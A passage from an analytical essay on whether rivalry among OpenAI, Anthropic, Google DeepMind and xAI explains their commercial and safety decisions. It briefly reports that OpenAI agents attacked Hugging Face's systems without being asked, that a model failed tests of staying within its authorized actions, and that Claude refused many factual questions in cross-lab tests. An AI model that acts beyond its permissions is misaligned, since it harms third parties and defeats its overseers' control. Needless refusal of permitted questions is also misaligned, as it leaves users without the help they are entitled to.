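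These emails are better evidence than most of what people say about the labs, because the founders wrote them at the time, years before they faced each other in court. But OpenAI chose which ones to publish in 2024, when it was defending itself against Musk.

They do show that the founders compared themselves with Google and didn't want it to be first, but it is less clear that this was rivalry. Google was the strongest company in the field, so people worried about one company controlling AI would have named Google regardless of how they felt about it. Musk also mentioned Facebook in his remark, and he had a practical reason to announce a large sum, because the new lab had to persuade well-paid researchers to join.

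In 2015, OpenAI also had no history of contests with Google. If its founders felt rivalry, it was more like the rivalry lower-ranked basketball teams felt toward the leader than the kind that grows out of close results. We can't tell from the emails whether Demis Hassabis or anyone else at Google felt the same way about OpenAI.

Repeated competition and close results came later. The two labs now sell similar models, and the lead changed four times in 2025, each time between them. They still release models close together. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. The companies behind them are less alike, because Google can fund its lab from its search and advertising business. The pair meets most of Kilduff's conditions for rivalry. But Google could also take most of OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI would have to watch it closely even if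 it had no special wish to beat it.

### OpenAI and xAI

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2017, he and Altman both wanted to be its chief executive. Sutskever and another co-founder objected in an email that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (an AI better than people at most tasks). ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the email and describes the power struggle as being at the center of the later lawsuit.

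Altman got the job and Musk left in 2018. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the Daily Dot, Musk wanted either full control or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and said as he left that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor. An email from Musk, which was an exhibit at the trial, supports part of this account. In the email, he wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI competing with Google (The Verge, 2026). Late in 2018, he told people at OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

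When Musk left OpenAI, he wrote about Google as the opponent. If he now especially wants to beat OpenAI, that wish probably developed later, perhaps after ChatGPT made a success of a company he had given up on. He founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year, arguing that it had abandoned its founding mission as a nonprofit. VentureBeat noted at the time that no founding agreement had appeared apart from some emails.

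The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $150 billion. He also wanted it to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026) and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts (Ruwitch, 2026).

On 18 May, a nine-person jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. It had deliberated for less than two hours after 11 days of testimony and arguments, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims.

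The money Musk sought in his lawsuit against OpenAI would have gone to charity and not to him, so he was paying for a long case that could badly damage OpenAI without directly enriching himself. Making such a sacrifice to pursue one competitor could be a sign of rivalry. The verdict is not evidence of anyone's motives, and it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to Musk.

But it has two other good explanations. Someone who believed his donations had been misused might ask for exactly these remedies. And xAI sells a competing product, so Musk could have gained a great deal if the court had broken up a stronger rival.

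The trial hurt both men's reputations, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), though OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, remained on track to sell shares to the public. Musk's public loss is also the kind of bitter defeat that Converse thinks people remember.

xAI's history with OpenAI is Musk's personal history. Most of xAI's engineers had nothing to do with the 2017 struggle, and they could adopt his view of OpenAI or ignore it. The pair also helps separate two possible causes of rivalry, because the labs share a dramatic past but their models have not been evenly matched since 2025. If Musk does feel intense rivalry toward OpenAI, a close contest between the labs' products can't be the main reason.

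### OpenAI and Anthropic

Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company in late 2020 with several colleagues. Their new company, Anthropic, promised to put safety first, and many OpenAI employees took the departures as a rebuke of Altman. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on unnamed people familiar with the companies, dates the rivalry to this split.

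Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, gives two accounts of why the group left. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarizes her reporting. In the first, which is also the official one, Amodei's group thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. Hagey finds plenty of evidence for this. One early argument was about whether OpenAI might someday sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable, while Brockman did not.

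The other account is personal. Amodei had been one of the main people behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he apparently tried to limit Brockman's influence over that work. He also felt that OpenAI repeatedly overlooked him for recognition and important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. By 2020, these grievances had made the disagreement about safety harder to resolve.

Both accounts could be true, since people who distrust each other's judgment about safety will also fight over who runs the project. But if the split was about safety, Anthropic's leaders should be about as hostile to any other lab they consider careless as they are to OpenAI, whereas if it was about slights and status, they should be hostile to particular people at OpenAI.

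According to Hagey, much of the conflict was between Amodei and Brockman, which complicates the usual story of a feud between Amodei and Altman. Hagey's account, which The Decoder summarizes, is a reporter's reconstruction of events that took place years earlier.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board suddenly fired Altman. Directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two labs under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive later testified that the board considered the idea only "extremely briefly", but the news infuriated many employees. Daily Sabah reports that they were still angry after Altman returned.

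The companies have also grown more alike. OpenAI first focused on consumers and Anthropic on businesses. Around late 2024, Amodei saw OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and moved researchers to work on them. A year later, Anthropic's coding tool did so well that OpenAI put more resources into its own coding product and into selling to businesses.

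By late November 2026, Parekh put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, with both companies worth around $1.2 trillion. The revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts money it passes on to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves out what it pays Microsoft.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also raced to sell shares to the public. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed with regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. Anthropic listed first, in November.

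### Releases on the same day

People often point to the timing of the two labs' new models as a sign of rivalry, and there are certainly many close pairs.

| Anthropic | OpenAI | Days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 7 |
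| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | New models, 22 September 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 8 |

*Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) covered the two labs' 22 September announcements together. In October, Hospodářské noviny's *OpenAI i Anthropic nabízí lepší AI bez placení* described the labs as still releasing products at the same time.

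Some of these coincidences would happen anyway, because the labs release so many models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 14 major models from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic between the start of 2026 and 18 November, a period with 230 weekdays. If each model had its own launch day and the labs picked weekdays at random, the number of days on which both launched something would be, on average:

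*14 × 12 / 230 ≈ 0.7*

There were at least two such days, 5 February and 22 September. Chance alone would produce two or more about one time in six, and the true odds are lower because labs often launch several models on one day. Luck is therefore a possible but not very good explanation.

By the same reasoning, though, we would expect about eight pairs of models to come out within a week of each other by chance. The eight-day gap in November is therefore almost no evidence of what the labs intended.

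Even if the labs time their launches on purpose, they may have ordinary reasons. A company that knows a competitor is about to announce a better model might bring its own launch forward to avoid losing customers and press attention, and it would do this against any serious competitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly watch each other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) set a price of $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also claimed that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, as FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reported. OpenAI chose the conditions of that comparison.

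Google was part of the same contest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that all three labs released new flagship models within ten days that month. Nobody has reported a personal quarrel behind the timing of Google's and OpenAI's launches on 17 and 18 November, although the dates alone might suggest that the two were rivals.

### Advertisements and a photograph

In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials attacking the idea of ads in AI chatbots. Altman called the commercials "deceptive" and said they misrepresented OpenAI's plans to sell advertising in ChatGPT. Later that month, at an AI summit in India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited the technology executives on stage to join hands. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, did not. A video of the moment spread widely.

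Daily Sabah reported that the two men refused to join hands. Altman said afterwards that he had been confused and hadn't known what they were supposed to do. The video fits both accounts, since people might avoid holding hands because they dislike each other or because they were caught by surprise and then felt awkward. The photograph became famous because viewers already believed there was a feud, so it adds little to the evidence for one.

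The advertisements are stronger evidence, because Anthropic planned and paid for them. But Anthropic had a good commercial reason to promote its product as ad-free when its largest competitor was about to introduce ads, and Altman had a good reason to answer claims that might drive away customers. A public feud can also win a company attention even if its managers feel no animosity.

Remarks that leaders did not mean for customers are somewhat better evidence. According to Hagey, people at Anthropic describe their company as a "healthier alternative" to OpenAI and compare Altman's operation to the tobacco industry. She also reports that Amodei internally called Altman "mendacious" after a dispute involving the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in an April memo that the company considered Anthropic's financial figures inflated.

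But leaders have reasons for what they tell their staff, too. Two people told Reuters that messages like Dresser's were meant to reassure employees demoralized by Anthropic's growth.

All of this is stronger evidence of hostility than of rivalry. Someone can despise a competitor's ethics, or call him dishonest, without caring much about beating him. Evidence of rivalry would be signs that Anthropic's leaders cared more about finishing ahead of OpenAI than ahead of an equally threatening lab, or that OpenAI's leaders felt the same way about Anthropic.

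Outsiders' descriptions don't help much either. Anastasios Angelopoulos said, "It's all-out war between these guys," but his company, Arena, ranks AI models and benefits when people find the contest exciting. Both labs declined to comment on their chief executives' rivalry.

Public insults may also create rivalry, as taunts from strangers seemed to do in experiments by Yip and colleagues. If employees react the same way, an advertisement run for commercial reasons could leave those at the other company with a grudge.

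### Pairs with less history

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are a good comparison for the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, because they compete under similar conditions but their founders have no known quarrel. They sell similar models to many of the same customers. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two days later.

Their results have also been close. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described Fable 5.2 as a response to Google's latest models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable then passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another independent ranking, with a score of 65. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets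 Dumb* that Fable leads only at its maximum setting. At the next setting down, the leading models tie at 62.

Unlike OpenAI, Google has invested in Anthropic. When Anthropic listed its shares, Google was one of seven companies that bought about $26 billion of additional shares in a private sale, FORSMILE reported. Google also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business and keeps part of the revenue. It therefore gains when Anthropic does well, which should make it less willing to accept losses to hold Anthropic back.

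Google's investment in Anthropic is some evidence against strong rivalry on Google's side, because a company that badly wanted to beat Anthropic would hesitate to give it money. But the people who decide on Google's investments are probably not the ones who build its models, and a researcher at DeepMind may still hate losing to Claude. Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in the same sale, so large companies may want a stake in whichever lab wins.

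The last two pairs involve xAI. Musk wanted to compete with Google years before he founded xAI, so he has some history with Google DeepMind. He and Amodei were both involved with OpenAI between 2016 and 2018, but this is a weak basis for a rivalry. According to The Decoder's timeline, Amodei lost trust in parts of OpenAI's leadership after crises and departures that partly involved Musk, but the timeline doesn't describe a conflict between the two men. xAI's recent models have also been well behind those of the other three labs, so it is a less obvious opponent for any of them.

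### Short histories

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Anthropic released Claude a few months later, and xAI followed in 2023. The basketball study would have left out competitors this new, so its tentative finding about long-run evenness can't be applied directly to the labs.

Still, OpenAI has led Anthropic for most of their shared history, and the two have been close to level only in 2026. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic spent about three years catching up. If long-run evenness matters most, their rivalry should be moderate today and grow if they stay level. If recent evenness is enough, their rivalry should already be strong.

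The reported hostility doesn't fit either version well, because it came before most of the contests. OpenAI employees felt rebuked in 2020 and were furious about the merger talks in November 2023, when GPT-4 was still far ahead. This order better fits the view that a few painful experiences can start a rivalry before there have been many contests. It also fits plain resentment, which can arise without competition.

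This reading relies on people's memories. The 2026 accounts of the split and the merger talks appeared when the companies were already widely known as bitter opponents. Someone who now sees Anthropic as the enemy may remember 2020 as more hostile than it was. Messages written at the time would be better evidence, like the emails OpenAI's founders wrote about Google.

The labs compete far more often than teams in a league. Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026, and each release gave the other labs a new result to compare with their own. If a year of online programming contests can create enough history to affect performance, a few years of frequent launches could produce some rivalry, at least among employees who follow the rankings closely.

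The table below compares the six pairs of labs on each cause of rivalry. "Documented" means dated releases, published scores, court records or emails from the time support the entry. "Reported" means the entry comes from press accounts, and "inferred" means it is a judgment based on the other evidence.

| Pair | Similarity | Repeated competition | Evenness | Shared past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Similar models, different parent companies (documented) | Frequent since 2022 (documented) | Four changes of lead in 2025 (documented) | OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to be first (documented); Google felt the same about OpenAI (no evidence) |
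| OpenAI and xAI | Similar products, xAI weaker (documented) | Since 2023 (documented) | Low since 2025 (documented) | Joint founding, power struggle and lawsuit (documented); a lasting wish to beat OpenAI in particular (inferred) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | High and increasing (documented) | Frequent since 2023, with several launches on the same day (documented) | OpenAI led for most of the period, close to level in 2026 (documented) | Departures of 2020 (documented); personal slights and anger over the merger talks (reported) |
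| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Similar models, different parent companies (documented) | Frequent since 2023 (documented) | Close in 2026 (documented) | Google invests in Anthropic and sells its models (documented); little personal rivalry (inferred) |
| Google DeepMind and xAI | Similar products, xAI weaker (inferred) | Since 2023 (documented) | Low in 2026 (documented) | Musk wanted to compete with Google by 2018 (documented) |
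| Anthropic and xAI | Similar products, xAI weaker (inferred) | Since 2023 (documented) | Low in 2026 (documented) | Amodei and Musk overlapped at OpenAI (documented); little rivalry from that time (inferred) |

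## Whether rivalry explains what the labs have done

The leaders of the four labs have enough shared history to be rivals, but we can't infer from this that rivalry has changed what their companies do. The labs sell similar products and each could take a lot of business from the others, so almost anything one does to another has some commercial reason.

### Four tests

Rivalry and ordinary incentives lead to different predictions in a few situations, which can serve as tests.

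| Test | What we would expect from rivalry | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal threat | A lab reacts more strongly to one competitor than to another that threatens it as much | The threats differ in a way outsiders can't see |
| Persistence | The reaction continues after the stakes have gone | Habit, or plans that are slow to change |
| Cost | A lab gives up something to hurt or outrank one competitor | A bad forecast, or a return that comes later |
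| News | A lab reacts to news of a competitor that changes nothing material | The news revealed something about the market |

The equal-threat and cost tests are closest to the definition of rivalry. The persistence test is of little use so far, because the labs are still competing for the same customers and researchers. The news test is hard to apply from outside the labs, because most news about a competitor is also news about the market.

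An action that passes none of these tests could still have come from rivalry. How much we learn from it depends on how much likelier the action would be with rivalry than without it:

*odds of rivalry afterwards = odds before × (chance of the action with rivalry / chance of the action without it)*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab would launch a product early 90% of the time if it felt rivalry and 60% of the time if it cared only about money. Someone who began with even odds should think rivalry 60% likely after seeing an early launch. Suppose also that the lab would spend heavily to harm one opponent, with nothing in return, 20% of the time if it felt rivalry and 2% of the time if it cared only about money. Someone who began with even odds and saw this instead should think rivalry about 91% likely. One expensive action that brought the lab no benefit beyond harming an opponent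 would therefore be better evidence of rivalry than several early launches.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI had most of the parts of a chatbot by the autumn of 2022. Some employees were working on a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was reportedly building a chat interface separately. OpenAI officials had considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. According to four unnamed people in the Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, he told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, more than three months before the date it had considered.

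If the account is right, OpenAI reacted to Anthropic, but it is harder to say that OpenAI reacted because the competitor was Anthropic. The first company with a popular chatbot could expect customers, publicity and a lot of information about how people use such a product. A rumour that any competitor was about to launch would have been a good reason to hurry, and hurrying was fairly easy because the work was well advanced. A company with no feelings about Anthropic might well have done the same.

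Applying the equal-threat test would mean comparing this with OpenAI's reaction to other chatbots. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, and DeepMind described one called Sparrow in September 2022. Neither is known to have set off a similar rush at OpenAI. That could be a sign of rivalry with Anthropic, but the threats were probably not equal, because Google had a search business to protect and seemed in no hurry to release a chatbot to the public.

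As with the accounts of the 2020 split, hindsight may also have turned a general worry about competitors into a worry about Anthropic.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2022 doesn't suggest much rivalry. It trained the first version of Claude early that year but held it back, it later said, to do safety research. If its founders had left OpenAI determined to beat it, releasing Claude then would have been a good opportunity. But the safety explanation is Anthropic's own, and a small new company may also have had practical reasons to wait.

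### The race to sell shares

In May 2026, many advisers expected OpenAI to take the first steps toward a stock-market listing, and OpenAI had told some investors that it was aiming for September. Anthropic announced its filing first. Executives at both companies pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans, and some banks working for both set up internal barriers to prevent leaks. Three people told Reuters that Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready so soon. He reportedly told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could.

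There were good reasons to want to be first, even though this looks like a company hurrying to beat one opponent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D. A. Davidson, pointed out that the first company to list could set the pattern for how such firms report their finances, and OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's way of counting revenue adds billions of dollars to the total. Both companies also needed enormous sums from many of the same investors. OpenAI filed only a week after Anthropic, which is too little time to prepare a filing from nothing, so it must already have been working on one.

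Daily Sabah mentions another motive, to establish the company's chief executive as the leading voice of AI. This is closer to the psychological stakes in Kilduff's theory. It could also be worth money, since a famous chief executive may attract investors and staff more easily.

OpenAI's later decisions are more informative. By the end of June, it was considering delaying its IPO until 2027 to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, Altman put the listing off, and *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) gave safety as the reason. He told Fortune that the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He also called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been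 pushed to 2027*). Anthropic listed on 19 November.

So OpenAI stopped trying to list first while it could still have tried. This counts against a rivalry so strong that OpenAI would have accepted almost any drawback to list before Anthropic. A milder rivalry could still have led Altman to push Friar in the spring, then given way once the drawbacks became clear.

Waiting to list may have hurt OpenAI badly in financial terms. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, and OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts are not strictly comparable. Pejic thinks OpenAI could now list only well below the $1.25 trillion valuation at which it last sought private money. If OpenAI's managers knew in September how their figures would compare with Anthropic's,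 they had a financial reason to wait as well as a safety reason.

Anthropic may have hurried too, since it filed earlier than advisers expected. But its revenue was growing very fast, and that is a good time for any company to sell shares.

### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on limits on military uses of Anthropic's models, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That Friday, Amodei wrote an angry memo to Anthropic's staff, which leaked the next week. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies".

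OpenAI's decision is easy to explain without rivalry. The Pentagon is a large customer, and when one supplier drops out, another will usually take the work. The decision would pass the cost test only if OpenAI had accepted worse terms than the contract justified in order to hurt Anthropic, and there is no evidence that it did. Altman also said at the time that he had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon had agreed, Anthropic would have had a way to become a supplier again.

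The memo may show more about Amodei's feelings, but OpenAI's deal to supply the Pentagon also left Anthropic with less power to insist on its limits. Most chief executives would be angry about this whoever the other company was, so the episode does not pass the news test.

One phrase in the memo does suggest that history mattered. Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "an example of who they really are", which sounds as if he was interpreting a new event in light of old ones. Converse and Reinhard would expect rivals to do this. But people also think this way about someone they have stopped trusting, even if they don't want to beat them.

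Comparing Amodei's reactions to different labs would help show whether rivalry explains them. The Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, so he could have been just as scathing about Google or xAI when they supplied the military on terms he disliked. But the leaked memo was about OpenAI, and outsiders don't know what he has told his staff about the other two.

### Different treatment of similar competitors

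Musk's behaviour in the spring of 2026 comes closer to passing the equal-threat test. OpenAI and Anthropic were both well ahead of xAI, and Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. At the end of February, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $25 billion, and Anthropic's had recently passed $19 billion, according to figures that Goldman cites. Yet Musk spent April and May in court trying to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, while Fortune reported in May that Anthropic was renting his data centre to cope with its growth.

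If Musk cared only about how much business each competitor could take from xAI, we would expect him to treat OpenAI and Anthropic more alike. His history with OpenAI is an obvious reason for the difference, but it could matter in several ways. He had given OpenAI money and thought it had misused the gift, so he had a legal claim against it and none against Anthropic. Anthropic was also paying rent for computers that xAI may not have needed. We can be fairly confident that the past affected Musk's behaviour, but much less confident that it did so by making him want to beat OpenAI.

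OpenAI has also aimed its pricing at one competitor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026 from the quarter before, helped by discounts intended to undercut Anthropic. These discounts don't clearly pass the cost test, even though OpenAI is losing a lot of money, because they seem to have worked and a challenger that wants more customers has to take most of them from the market leader. Anthropic was that leader, with 55% of what businesses spent on direct access to language models, according to an estimate that Pejic cites.

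### Safety decisions and competitors

There is good evidence that competition has affected the labs' safety decisions. It is much less clear that rivalry with a particular lab has.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days, rather than the months they once had, to test new models for dangerous abilities. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both could be true, since a company under pressure has more reason to look for faster tests.

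One of the models in the report was o3, which OpenAI released that month. Google DeepMind had taken the lead from OpenAI on Epoch AI's index in March, and OpenAI regained it with o3. So if OpenAI was hurrying because of a competitor, it was most likely Google, although OpenAI's most bitter history is with Anthropic and Musk. This fits the idea that OpenAI responds to whoever is ahead, but it is only one release, and staff may have had several competitors in mind.

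In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. Under a new clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also said it would check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

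The clause applies to any developer, so it describes competition in general. The reasoning seems to be that OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm once another developer has released a dangerous system. A company could believe this without caring who that developer was.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the safeguards Anthropic must have to what its models can do. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough. According to Goldman, Anthropic will no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model simply because it doesn't yet know how to make the model safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

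Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a worry about other companies' carelessness rather than enmity toward them. The condition about a lead is also what we would expect from the 2013 race model, in which a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. Like OpenAI's clause, the condition refers to competitors in general and doesn't single out OpenAI.

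Later documents use similar language. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. OpenAI wrote in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

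None of these texts contains evidence of rivalry in the psychological sense, but we shouldn't expect them to, because a company's lawyers are unlikely to let it announce that it will take more risks to beat Anthropic or OpenAI. How the labs apply their rules would be more informative. If OpenAI used its clause after a careless release by Anthropic but ignored an equally careless one by Google, that would be a sign of rivalry.

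A lab can also want to lead for the sake of safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company pressures others to copy its practices. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. He admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

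If he means this, Anthropic has a reason to care about relative standing that is unrelated to self-worth or old grievances. It would want to be ahead of every lab it could influence. The effect on the race could still be harmful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's approach leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the better practices are worth the added racing.

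### Cooperation between opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated on safety. In August 2025, they published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions in some tests, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. The models tested were already public, although Goldman writes that the labs have tested each other's models before release.

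Rivalry makes people less willing to cooperate, so the exercise is evidence that a feud doesn't govern everything the two labs do. But each lab gave up fairly little by taking part, and got free testing, good publicity and a chance to publish the other's faults. Around the same time, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because it believed OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. The labs could apparently keep safety work separate from a commercial dispute, at least on this occasion.

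A more important case followed in September 2026. That summer, without being asked to, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei could have presented the attack as proof that OpenAI was reckless, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and said every leading lab should act as if the attack had happened to it.

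Dario Amodei called for the labs to slow down and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. Altman replied within hours and pledged to match the commitment. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes him as saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Musk also responded favourably.

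If we look for selfish motives behind hostile acts, we should look for them behind friendly ones too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down, and a leader benefits if the rankings stay the same. This explains Amodei's proposal better than Altman's support for it, because OpenAI had fallen behind in revenue and would have had less reason to preserve the rankings. But OpenAI's newest model was slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index at the time, so Altman may not have thought his company was losing.

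The labs may also share an interest in rules that burden smaller companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's later proposals for legislation on these grounds, arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators while small ones can't. This shared interest could lead two companies that dislike each other to support the same rules, much as firms that meet in many markets may hold back from attacking each other without being friends. The signatories of the July statement have less to gain from burdening smaller companies, and many of them work for competing labs.

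### Pauses that cost something

A pause is better evidence than a statement of support because it gives competitors time to catch up. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. Also in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

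During OpenAI's pause, Anthropic continued to release models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI returned with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If OpenAI's leaders had cared most about staying ahead of Anthropic, they would have been much less likely to pause. The pause is therefore evidence that rivalry did not outweigh all their other concerns.

OpenAI's pause doesn't show an absence of rivalry, because the company had pressing reasons to stop. Its agents had already attacked another company, and a second serious incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. A lab that badly wanted to beat Anthropic might still pause if it thought carrying on would be disastrous for itself. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms facing a shared risk also predicts more restraint when the danger is greater.

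Anthropic has also accepted delays. In October, Amodei wrote that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on making the next one more capable. It said it was moving more than 100 employees from that kind of research to safety work.

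The delay in training is hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough for training to resume. The post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. It probably lost less than six weeks of progress, since UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also said it would extend the pause if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

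### What became of the September pledges

Amodei's and Altman's promises about access for outside evaluators can be compared with what their companies did over the next eleven weeks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object when it does.

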